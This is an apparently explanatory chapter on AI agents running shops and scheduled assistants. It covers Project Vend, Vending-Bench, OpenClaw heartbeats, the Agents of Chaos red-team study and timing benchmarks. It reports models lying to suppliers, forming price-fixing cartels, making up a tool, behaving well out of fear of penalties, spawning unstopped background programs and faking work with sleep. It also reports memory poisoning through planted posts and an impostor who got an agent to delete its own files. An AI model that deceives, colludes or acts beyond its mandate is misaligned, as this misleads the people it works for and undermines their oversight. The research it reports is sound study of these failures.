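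In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs repeated the experiment with real stock and real customers in Project Vend. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. Under its instructions, which Willison's *Project Vend* quotes in part, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

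The model could search the web, change prices, keep notes and write emails asking people from Andon Labs to restock the shelves. Customers wrote to it on Slack, so many of its inputs came from people, as in a chat. Some of the model's information about its surroundings was false. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

The shop lost money, mostly through poor judgement. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, the model bought many metal cubes and sold them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The model also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount,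 the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also falsely believed in a payment account that it had invented, and told customers to send money there.

A chat model learns to be agreeable, but in a shop every concession costs money. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven machines in company offices, gives an extreme example involving Claude Sonnet 4. A customer proposed paying $1,000 for store credit worth $50,000. The model repeated both figures correctly, called the deal an incredible investment, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It knew the prices, so better information about them would not have helped. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, at least for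 a while.

### The agent that promised to wear a blazer

The best-known episode of Project Vend began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when the model described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the model threatened to look for another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

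On the morning of 1 April, the model told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. The model then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Correction from real people had not been enough by itself to stop the model from claiming to be a person. It stopped after its outputs mentioned that it was April Fool's Day and it invented an explanation for the claim. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and nobody had planned a joke. The model gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

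Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the model recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, since the model's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack, but doesn't claim that this was the cause. Self-conditioning could explain how the claims grew, because a model whose context already includes its own claim to have attended a contract signing in person is more likely to continue as someone with a body. This wouldn't explain why the model invented Sarah, and Anthropic doesn't describe testing the explanation by rerunning the model with those messages removed.

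It is also unclear whether the model treated itself as human or was playing a part. Anthropic describes it as slipping into role-play. Andon Labs' other agents show that a false statement about the business need not come from a false belief. Asked for the names of its pricing team, an agent running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned that it had no such names and shouldn't make any up, then listed four people. GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and gave the tool's name and inputs when a founder of Andon Labs pressed it. Even when he threatened to shut the system down, GPT-5 offered only to stop using the tool. The blazer claim differs from these cases because the emails to security suggest that the model was acting on the confusion and not only answering questions about itself.

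### Procedures, a chief executive and better records

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 replaced the older model. The harness now showed what the shop had paid for each item, and the model gained a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and payment links so it could collect money before placing an order. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

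Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts over the same period, and its staff had grown tired of haggling, so it's unclear from the profits which change mattered most. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures that made the model research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. These procedures help with two of the failures by putting correct facts into the context and delaying the agreeable reply.

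Supervision by another agent helped less. Anthropic added a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which used the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Stricter prompts eventually stopped most of these conversations. Andon Labs had seen similar escalation in its own machines, where the most grandiose language usually appeared between agents. In one case, after staff had not responded to refund requests for some time, an agent filled its reasoning and notes with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse.

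Strangers could still ruin the business. Anthropic and Andon Labs let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run a vending machine with $1,000 to start. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and the business failed. At Anthropic, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

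In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office machine had worked so well after six months that it became boring, and that he doubted a person could do much better. He gave no financial accounts to support this, and his company's business is running such agents. By then, Andon Labs had given another Claude-based agent, Luna, a larger job. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop with two human employees and $100,000 in starting money.

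### Vending-Bench 2 and the models of 2026

The real machines also changed the simulator. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may overcharge or cheat, deliveries come late, wholesalers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year, and only its bank balance at the end counts. It also has better tools for notes and reminders. The prompt gives it a man's name, Charles Paxton, but describes it as an autonomous AI agent. The September 2026 leaderboard included these averages from five runs each:

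| Model | Final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |

Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The rules differ too much to compare these directly with the 2025 scores. But the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas on average every model in the first version eventually stopped selling. The 2026 leaders also don't seem to have the long breakdowns over a late delivery that older models had.

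They may still be far from the best possible result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. That figure does not come from a person playing.

Some of the money now comes from dishonesty, which differs from the three failures because the model has its facts right. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's rates. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever doing so.

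Results on price-fixing vary just as much. In the Arena version, where several models run competing machines at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it did so despite having recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

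### Whether the models treated the shop as a simulation

A model that thinks the suppliers are software may not regard lying to them as harmful. Its Vending-Bench results would then be a poor guide to how it would behave in a real shop. Signs that models are aware of the simulation go back to the first version of the benchmark, where o3-mini wrote in its failed run that it would "advance the simulation to the next day". The phrase naturally describes a tool that makes a night pass instantly, and it doesn't show that the model reasoned any further about its situation.

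*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, an Andon Labs post from May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 knew it was in a simulation, and that this sometimes led it to consider what punishments the simulator might contain. It turned down a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused a similar deal on grounds of ethics and integrity. Andon Labs concludes that the newer model behaved well out of fear of consequences. The quoted refusal is weak evidence for this, since a shopkeeper who knew competition law could have written the same sentence about a real market.

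A model's good behaviour in a simulated shop is less reassuring if it depends on expecting a penalty there, but knowing it is in a simulation doesn't always make a model behave well. Claude Fable 5, released after Opus 4.8, went back to deceiving suppliers and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. A direct test would be to make one model the same dishonest offer in a simulated shop and in a real one. The question is becoming more pressing because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests in general than GPT-6 Astra did, as thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports.

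## OpenClaw and assistants woken on a timer

The shop agents had work waiting for them every simulated morning, but a personal assistant often has nothing to do until its owner sends a message. A language model can't start on its own, so a developer adds a timer to make the assistant act without a request. When the timer fires, the harness sends the model a message, and the model responds much as it would to its owner.

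The best-known assistant of this kind is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computer or a rented server. It connects a language model the owner chooses to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, and gives the model files, tools and a memory. It spread quickly in early 2026, and other developers soon built variants. In OpenClaw, the scheduled message is called a heartbeat.

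The term "heartbeat" predates OpenClaw. In MemGPT, a 2023 research system that let a language model manage its own memory, the model could request a heartbeat as part of a tool call. The harness then called the model again as soon as the tool finished, instead of waiting for the user's next message. A MemGPT heartbeat continued work already under way, whereas an OpenClaw heartbeat starts a turn when nothing is happening. MemGPT also allowed timed events, which are closer to OpenClaw's heartbeats.

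### One heartbeat from timer to reply

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents the design the program used until at least July 2026. For example, an owner might write a two-line checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, asking the assistant to check for urgent email and changes to the day's calendar.

At 10:00 the timer fires. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. The harness skips the heartbeat, without calling the model, if the time is outside the hours the owner has set or if the checklist contains only headings and blank lines. If the assistant is busy, the harness postpones the heartbeat. If the checklist file doesn't exist, the heartbeat goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

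The harness then assembles the input from text files in the assistant's workspace. One file describes the assistant's personality and another how it should behave, while others cover the owner, the tools and long-term memory. The model can edit all of them, including its own instructions. Accounts differ on how many of these files the harness inserts automatically. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of six OpenClaw agents, describes the main files as part of the input on every turn. According to one passage in *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from Bau Lab, the university lab that ran those agents, the personality file is already in the input, but according to another, the model opens it as its first action. Either way, the input normally includes the running conversation with the owner, and the heartbeat arrives as the next message in that conversation.

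The heartbeat is a short fixed message in the user role, which is meant for a person's messages. It instructs the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly and not repeat old tasks from earlier chats. It ends with "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK." Unlike Voyager's status block in Minecraft, the heartbeat contains hardly any status, so the model has to use tools to find out what is in the inbox, just as the planner for the Mobipick robot had to request a snapshot of the room.

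An owner can also give each check its own interval, such as 30 minutes for email and two hours for the calendar. The harness records when each check last ran and includes only those that are due, which is sensible because models judge elapsed time poorly.

The model reads the mail, does whatever the checklist requires and ends with a reply. The harness looks for HEARTBEAT_OK at the start or end of that reply. If the marker is there, the harness removes it, then discards the remaining text if it is 300 characters or shorter. The replies in the table are invented.

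| Model's reply | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| HEARTBEAT_OK | Discards it |
| Two newsletters, nothing urgent. HEARTBEAT_OK | Discards it |
| Your 3 pm meeting is now at 2 pm. | Treats it as an alert |
| Your 3 pm meeting is now at 2 pm. HEARTBEAT_OK | Discards it |

In the last row, the owner misses a meeting because the model added the marker to a real alert. OpenClaw's documentation warns against this, but a rule based on length can't distinguish a short alert from a short remark. A more robust option lets the model finish by calling a tool with a separate field for whether to notify the owner. The harness then follows that field and ignores the wording.

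By default, the heartbeat runs without sending anything to an outside app, so the owner has to choose a channel before an alert about the meeting can reach a phone.

### A reply that means "nothing to report"

A chat model ends each turn with text for the reader, which suits a person who has just asked a question. If a model woken every half hour did the same, it would send up to 48 messages a day, most of them reporting nothing new in the inbox, and its owner would soon stop reading them. When the model has nothing to report, it can instead reply HEARTBEAT_OK, which the harness recognises and discards.

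A model with no accepted way to do nothing may also look for something to do, as models in loops with no task often do. The harnesses for the docking robot and the simulated vending machine kept sending instructions to continue after the model had stopped finding useful actions, and no reply from the model could end the exchange. OpenClaw's ban on repeating old tasks is meant to keep the model from inventing work. Hermes Agent, a similar assistant from the AI company Nous Research, adds an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed.

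It is hard to completely stop a model from replying when it has nothing to report. In an example from Nous Research's documentation for this feature, *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the model checks on some automatic software tests every 15 minutes. It finds 14 of 37 finished and writes the user a message that ends with "Nothing to report yet." In messaging apps, Hermes Agent can avoid this by accepting a marker such as NO_REPLY after a heartbeat and sending nothing. If the model gives the same marker in answer to a person, the person gets a notice to try again, since silence would look like a fault to somebody waiting for an answer.

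Because the quiet replies are discarded, the owner hears nothing both when there is nothing to report and when the timer has failed. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents' scheduled tasks often didn't run. An OpenClaw owner could choose to see every HEARTBEAT_OK, but that would bring back the 48 messages. A log of completed runs is a better solution, since the owner can check it when they suspect a failure.

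### What 48 wake-ups cost

A heartbeat in a long conversation sends the whole conversation to the model just to check whether anything has happened. OpenClaw estimates that a wake-up uses roughly 100,000 tokens with the full history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. For illustration, the table uses these figures and an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens.

24 hours ÷ 30 minutes = 48 wake-ups a day

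| Input | Tokens per wake-up | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 100,000 | 4,800,000 | $14.40 |
| Fresh session, larger | 5,000 | 240,000 | $0.72 |
| Fresh session, smaller | 2,000 | 96,000 | $0.29 |

Over 30 days, the full conversation would cost $432 and the fresh sessions about $9 to $22, even if nothing ever needed attention. The actual bill could be higher because each tool call usually leads to another model call with the same history, so checking an inbox in three calls would roughly triple the input. It could be lower because many providers charge less for text that repeats a recent input, although their stored copy may expire before the next heartbeat.

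Owners can also limit wake-ups to the hours between 9:00 and 22:00, which leaves 26 a day, or 2.6 million tokens with the full history. Using a cheaper model for heartbeats also lowers the cost, but it caused a fault in OpenClaw when the heartbeat shared the owner's conversation. The cheaper model could remain selected after the heartbeat, and the owner's next message would then fail because the conversation was too long for that model.

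### The same conversation or a fresh one

Hermes Agent offers both arrangements as separate commands. Its `/heartbeat` command sends a recurring instruction into the current conversation, and its `cron` command runs a scheduled job in a new session each time. Nous Research recommends the heartbeat when the instruction depends on what the user and the model have been discussing, and the scheduled job when the instruction makes sense on its own.

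For example, a user who has spent an hour fixing a program with the model might ask it to watch the tests and mention anything related to the bug. If the check runs in the same conversation, the model has the discussion of the bug in its input. In a fresh session, the user would have to describe the bug in the instruction and might leave out an important detail. A daily weather report doesn't need the earlier discussion, and running it in the conversation would only add clutter.

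When heartbeats and user messages share a conversation, the harness needs a rule for which goes first. Hermes Agent sends a heartbeat only between turns, and a waiting user message takes priority. It also merges missed heartbeats. If the program is off for three hours with a ten-minute interval, the model receives one message afterwards instead of 18. Merging suits checks on the current state of something, since 18 checks in a row would return the same answer, but not a job such as recording the temperature every ten minutes, where each missed reading leaves a gap.

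A shared conversation also keeps the heartbeats' results in the model's context, along with any text the model read while the owner was away. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could go wrong. An assistant checks email in the background and reads a message, apparently from a colleague, that recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never opens the message. Days later, the owner asks the assistant to install the software, and the assistant picks that version without mentioning where the advice came from.

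To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment. They planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references where OpenClaw agents would read them during heartbeats. The posts contained ordinary misinformation and no hidden commands. In the worst conditions, the claims misled the agents later in the same session 61 per cent of the time. Routine note-taking copied the claims into long-term memory up to 91 per cent of the time, and they influenced answers in a new session up to 76 per cent of the time. Apparent agreement among many other agents had the strongest immediate effect.

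These are maximum rates, from a version of OpenClaw released in January 2026, so they don't measure the risk to a typical owner. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more natural setting, in which harmless posts surrounded the false ones and the harness trimmed old text from the context, and some false claims still reached later sessions.

In February, a developer proposed removing heartbeats that ended in HEARTBEAT_OK from the stored conversation. This would reduce clutter and might also prevent self-conditioning, in which a long run of quiet replies makes another one more likely. It wouldn't remove the text the agent read during a heartbeat that led to an alert. Running each heartbeat in a fresh session keeps what the agent reads from directly entering the owner's conversation, but if that session can write to the long-term memory file, a false claim can still reach the conversation through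 the file.

### From heartbeats to scheduled jobs

OpenClaw's documents appear to contradict each other about whether heartbeats still exist. *Heartbeat* describes them as a working feature, while *Heartbeat migration* describes them as retired and explains how to convert them into ordinary scheduled jobs. Neither document has a date, but the migration guide must be later because it explains how to convert the settings that *Heartbeat* describes. The guide covers settings that shipped from July 2026 onward, and its commands use "automations", OpenClaw's current name for all scheduled work.

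In the current design, a heartbeat is one scheduled job among others. Setting up OpenClaw creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes in the assistant's main conversation. The job waits until the assistant is idle and sends anything worth reporting to the owner's private messages. When there is nothing to report, the assistant now answers NO_REPLY. A private note attached to the job replaces the checklist file.

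The loop has hardly changed, but the owner has more control over it. Each job has its own schedule, prompt, model and choice of session, so the owner can have the agent check the inbox within the existing conversation and prepare a nightly report in a new one. A job can record a result without sending a message. The history shows separately whether a job ran and whether its result reached anyone, which helps the owner tell a quiet inbox from a broken timer when no message arrives.

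Converted heartbeats lose the filter that stopped the same alert from going out twice. The default job also still uses the main conversation, so false claims may well still be able to enter the owner's session the way they did in January.

### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* tested OpenClaw in February 2026, under the older design. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents over Discord and email, often trying to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five more in which the researchers' attempts mostly did not work. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The study gives examples of what can go wrong but does not measure how often it does.

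The agents also had more freedom than OpenClaw recommends. They could run any command on their machines, and people other than their owners could write to them directly, although OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people out of such channels.

The timer caused less trouble than one might expect, partly because the agents seldom used it. An agent could have written itself a to-do list in HEARTBEAT.md and worked through it every half hour, but the agents nearly always asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, even when told to act autonomously. This is unsurprising for models trained to answer people. Software faults may explain part of it, since scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February. But the agents rarely scheduled work on their own initiative after the upgrade either.

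Bau Lab gives a more enthusiastic account, in which agents repaired a broken email connection at 3 a.m. without being asked. The study's description of the original email setup suggests that such repairs, if they happened, were not typical. One agent failed to register for an account or log in through its browser, and its owner had to work through the problem with help from a separate coding assistant.

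One failure did come directly from repetition. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. The instruction would have applied once in a chat, but in a loop it also needed a rule for which messages were finished, just as the delivery robot outside room 214 needed a count of its waits. The owner eventually limited the agent to unread mail.

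In another case, a researcher who owned neither agent told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's posts with a thought and a follow-up question, so every reply required another. The agents set up scheduled jobs to continue the exchange and began designing a protocol for working together. Shapira and colleagues originally reported that this lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Their later web version says it lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended the jobs themselves. The later figure is more credible because that version links to the logs, and it makes the episode much less alarming. The scheduled jobs kept the exchange going, but it could start only because someone other than the owners could give the agents orders.

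Permissions mattered more when the same person asked Ash to put a time stamp in a file and watch for it to go out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, reported that setup was complete and moved on. The heartbeat played no part in this. A chat model without access to a command line could have suggested the same programs, but a person would have had to run them.

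### Confusion about who was speaking

Flux once mistook its own Discord posts for messages from a second copy of itself. A researcher had asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord, where Flux's posts came back to it labelled with its account number. Flux began publishing its source code to compare with the other copy's. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did nothing about it, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

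An ordinary chat program avoids this confusion by putting the model's earlier messages in the assistant role. On Discord, Flux's messages apparently came back to it in the same form as other people's, distinguished only by an identifier. The confusion did more harm because Flux could post freely, but neither the timer nor excessive permissions caused it. A line in the input stating Flux's own account number might have prevented it.

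The most damaging mistake was Ash accepting an impostor as its owner. After Ash refused a researcher's requests, the researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name, where Ash had no record of the earlier refusals and accepted the researcher as Chris. It followed instructions to delete the files holding its memory, personality and tool settings, and the researcher was able to rename it and reassign administrative access.

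This failure happened because the agent accepted a display name as proof of ownership and could erase its own files without a further check. It could have happened without a timer. Starting a session with an empty context keeps out false claims from earlier sessions, but here it also removed the agent's reason to be suspicious.

In another case, Ash had too little freedom rather than too much. It had published a document naming several researchers without their consent, and one of them pressed it for larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the Discord server. But Ash could not remove itself from the server or block incoming messages. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but whenever someone new wrote, the harness delivered the message and Ash answered it. The exchange stopped mattering when Chris told Ash that it could stay.

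## Tests of timing and of the software around the model

OpenClaw's harness records when each scheduled check last ran because a model can't keep track of this itself. Nothing in a model changes between calls, so if the harness sends the same text after a minute or a week, the model can't tell the difference. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that even during a call, a model processes tokens and does not directly perceive how long it takes to produce them. Elapsed time has to reach the model through its input, for example as a time stamp or the result of a clock tool.

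Recent tests show that models often use this information badly, and also that a change of harness can halve a model's score.

### Deciding whether an old reading is still good

Suppose the invented delivery robot is still waiting outside room 214, losing about one percentage point of charge per minute. An assistant reads the robot's battery level, and later someone asks the assistant whether the robot can get back to base.

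| | One minute later | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 32% at 14:06:51 on 6 October | 32% at 14:06:51 on 6 October |
| Question arrives | 14:07:51 on 6 October | 14:06:51 on 7 October |
| Elapsed time | 60 seconds | 86,400 seconds |
| Actual charge | About 31% | 0%, since about 14:39 on 6 October |
| Better response | Answer from the old reading | Read the battery again |

Without time stamps, the model's input is the same in both cases. A model that always answers from the old reading gets the second case wrong, and one that always reads the battery again makes an unnecessary call in the first.

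Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a dataset of choices like this one, called TicToc. It covers 76 scenarios, from lists of UN members, which hardly ever change, to stock orders, which change within seconds. GPT-4o generated conversations from handwritten examples, and 1,864 remained after checks by another model and by people. Each ends with a question that the model can answer from an earlier tool result or after a new tool call. Each conversation has three versions, with different gaps before the last question. The gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for fast-changing subjects, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for slow-changing ones.

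Students and paid crowd workers judged whether the assistant should answer directly or call the tool, and could mark a choice as uncertain. At least five people judged each version. The researchers rejected surveys with repeated contradictions, such as wanting a new reading after a short gap but not after a long one. They kept only the 3,016 versions, a little over half, on which people clearly preferred one response. Most of the models' mistakes are therefore not matters of taste, but the results don't cover doubtful cases.

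The main measure averages a model's success on the two kinds of case:

score = ½ × (share of "call the tool" cases right + share of "answer directly" cases right)

A model that always calls the tool scores ½ × (100 + 0) = 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The best of the 18 models tested scored just above 55 per cent without time stamps, and none scored above 65 per cent with them.

Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. People had seen the elapsed time written out, while the models had to subtract one time stamp from another. But when Cheng and colleagues also gave the models the elapsed time in words, most did no better, and the rest gained at most 4 percentage points. Time stamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not a new reading was needed. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, so they may have been using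 the number of turns to judge how old a reading was. The number of turns would be a poor guide to age in a status-update loop, where a hundred turns can take two minutes or two days.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples, including a houseplant whose soil can't dry out in five minutes, considerably improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five small open models to favour the response people preferred, giving more weight to the clearest cases, and all five improved greatly on 26 scenarios that were not in the training data. The input format had not changed, so before this training the models had failed to use information they already had.

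The models TicToc tested date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores may not hold for current ones. A loop also avoids part of the problem if the harness puts a fresh battery reading in every status update. The problem remains for facts the model looked up itself, such as the old view of a table that the Mobipick robot relied on when it put down a box.

### ChronoState supplies the time outside the text

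A time stamp in the prompt can get lost in a long context, and text from a stranger can contradict it. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried feeding the number of elapsed seconds into the model's internal calculations rather than writing it in the text.

Their system first turns the elapsed time τ into 31 numbers. Thirty are sines and cosines of τ divided by intervals from 2 seconds to a week, and the last is log(1 + τ), which is 4.11 for a minute and 11.37 for a day. At 35 points inside the model, the system then changes the internal values h:

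h′ = h + α × (γ × h + β)

Here γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α is a learned setting that controls how strongly they act. Since α starts at zero, the modified model at first behaves like the original. The researchers trained these additions and some small adapters, about 0.3 per cent of the parameters, and left the rest of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged.

Each test question describes a situation and offers four actions. For example, the prompt might give the lifetime of a stored file, and the model has to choose whether to reuse or refresh it. The right answer depends on both the prompt and the elapsed time.

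| Model | Elapsed time supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the hidden channel | Correct time, hidden | 93.05% |
| Trained for the hidden channel | None | 55.11% |
| Trained for the hidden channel | Time from another question, hidden | 33.23% |
| Trained for time stamps | Correct time, in the prompt | 98.93% |
| Untrained | Correct time, in the prompt | 37.38% |
| Untrained | None | 37.31% |

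The hidden channel affects the model's choices, but ordinary time stamps worked better once the model was trained to use them. Without that training, the model gained almost nothing from time stamps, which fits the TicToc results.

ChronoState relies on an outside program to measure the time, and if that program is wrong, the model usually follows it. When the wrong time pointed to a different available answer, the model chose that answer in about 90 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell to 50.65 per cent on questions about when a usage quota resets, which appeared in training only as part of more complicated questions. The tests used artificial multiple-choice questions on one small model and did not include a continuing loop.

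Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple rules. A harness could check whether the robot's battery reading is more than five minutes old and, if so, take a new one, without leaving the decision to the model.

### Working for a requested length of time

Newer models can handle some timing tasks well if they have access to a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks, from about a minute to 60 hours, and gave them a tool to check the time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, which many users would prefer unless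 they had asked for a set amount of work.

Good timing didn't always mean that the model kept working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs the researchers reviewed, the model appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. The results also don't suggest that the models have an internal clock. When the researchers asked models to estimate how long a finished run had taken, removing the time information from the record more than doubled Astra's typical error and multiplied Sol's by five.

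Telling models how much time remains can also help them in negotiations. According to *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better if the harness told them how much time was left. The models tested on TicToc gained far less from stated times, perhaps because they also had to judge how quickly a hotel room or a stock price changes, which a countdown doesn't require.

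### One smart home in several harnesses

Timing also involves actions that have to happen later, such as running a heater for an hour and then checking the room. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such jobs in W2W-Bench, a set of 11 task families ranging from photographing documents to running a simulated laboratory. Every task runs as a status-update loop, and a separate program scores the run afterwards using information the model never receives.

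The researchers ran the same models in several harnesses, with 10 to 30 cases per system for each task. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex is OpenAI's. Pi and Factory Droid come from other developers, and Hermes is Nous Research's assistant. In the smart-home task, the model controls a home with 39 devices. Its score, out of 100, combines the final state of the home with timing, safety, recovery from faults and errors during the run.

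| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 93.61 | Not tested |
| Codex | Not tested | 95.15 |
| Pi | 91.15 | 92.81 |
| Hermes | 75.43 | 67.30 |
| Factory Droid | 45.08 | 60.51 |

Opus 5 scored 48.5 points lower in Factory Droid than in Claude Code. The harness also changed which model scored higher, with Opus 5 ahead of Sol in Hermes and behind it in Factory Droid. In Pi, the two were less than 2 points apart. The samples are small and the results table has no margins of error, so gaps of a few points mean little, but a 48.5-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

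Opus 5 did get its best result in Factory Droid on a task that involved diagnosing patients from recorded measurements. Its first diagnosis was right in 73.33 per cent of cases, compared with 63.33 per cent in Claude Code. If each system had 30 cases, as these percentages suggest, the difference is only three patients. Looking at more data doesn't explain the better result, since Opus 5 looked at 34.6 hours of later measurements in Factory Droid and 48 hours in Pi, where it scored 55.56 per cent.

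### Actions that the models did not check

Fifteen of the smart-home tasks included timing requirements. Opus 5 in Claude Code met all the timing requirements in 10 of these tasks, and Astra and Sol in Codex each did so in 8. These systems often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was not in the required state at the next check, or the room did not reach the right temperature by the deadline. In Hermes, some runs never scheduled the later action. In Pi, some runs stopped because a request to the model failed, which is a fault in the system rather than in the model's judgement. Dai and colleagues don't explain the low smart-home scores in Factory Droid, so it is unclear whether the system withheld information, lost earlier results or failed in some other way.

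A scheduled command can run as planned without achieving its purpose. A heater may switch on at six and still leave the room cold at seven because a window is open. To catch this, the model has to check the temperature early enough to respond. This is the same problem as a robot's failed grasp, except that the result may take an hour to appear.

Models also failed to respond properly to changes they could see. In a building task, a structure of two toy bricks slid about 21 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra treated this as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. Opus 5 declared a recovery successful after the supporting bricks had moved by 66 to 73 millimetres, then planned to place the next brick at the old location. In another case, Opus 5 noticed that the base brick had moved, but put it back upside down and built on top of it. The paper's counts of successful and failed recoveries for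 Opus 5 add up to 11, although there were only 10 cases, so the examples are more useful than the percentages.

### How much of W2W-Bench is physical

The paper's abstract describes a harness connected to "real-world components including robotic arms, cameras, and sensors". According to its appendices, however, nine of the 11 task families use simulators or computer-generated scenes, including all those with robot arms, cameras, household devices and laboratory equipment. The other two use existing document pages and recorded measurements from hospital patients. Some of the data therefore came from the physical world, but no model moved a physical object in the described tasks.

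Using a simulated home limits what the results show about robots, because a simulated camera doesn't get dirty and a simulated heater behaves as its program specifies. It is less of a problem for comparing harnesses, since they all ran the same simulated home. The fall from 93.61 to 45.08 is good evidence that the software around a model can limit it, though neither number predicts how well Opus 5 would run a real house.

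### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

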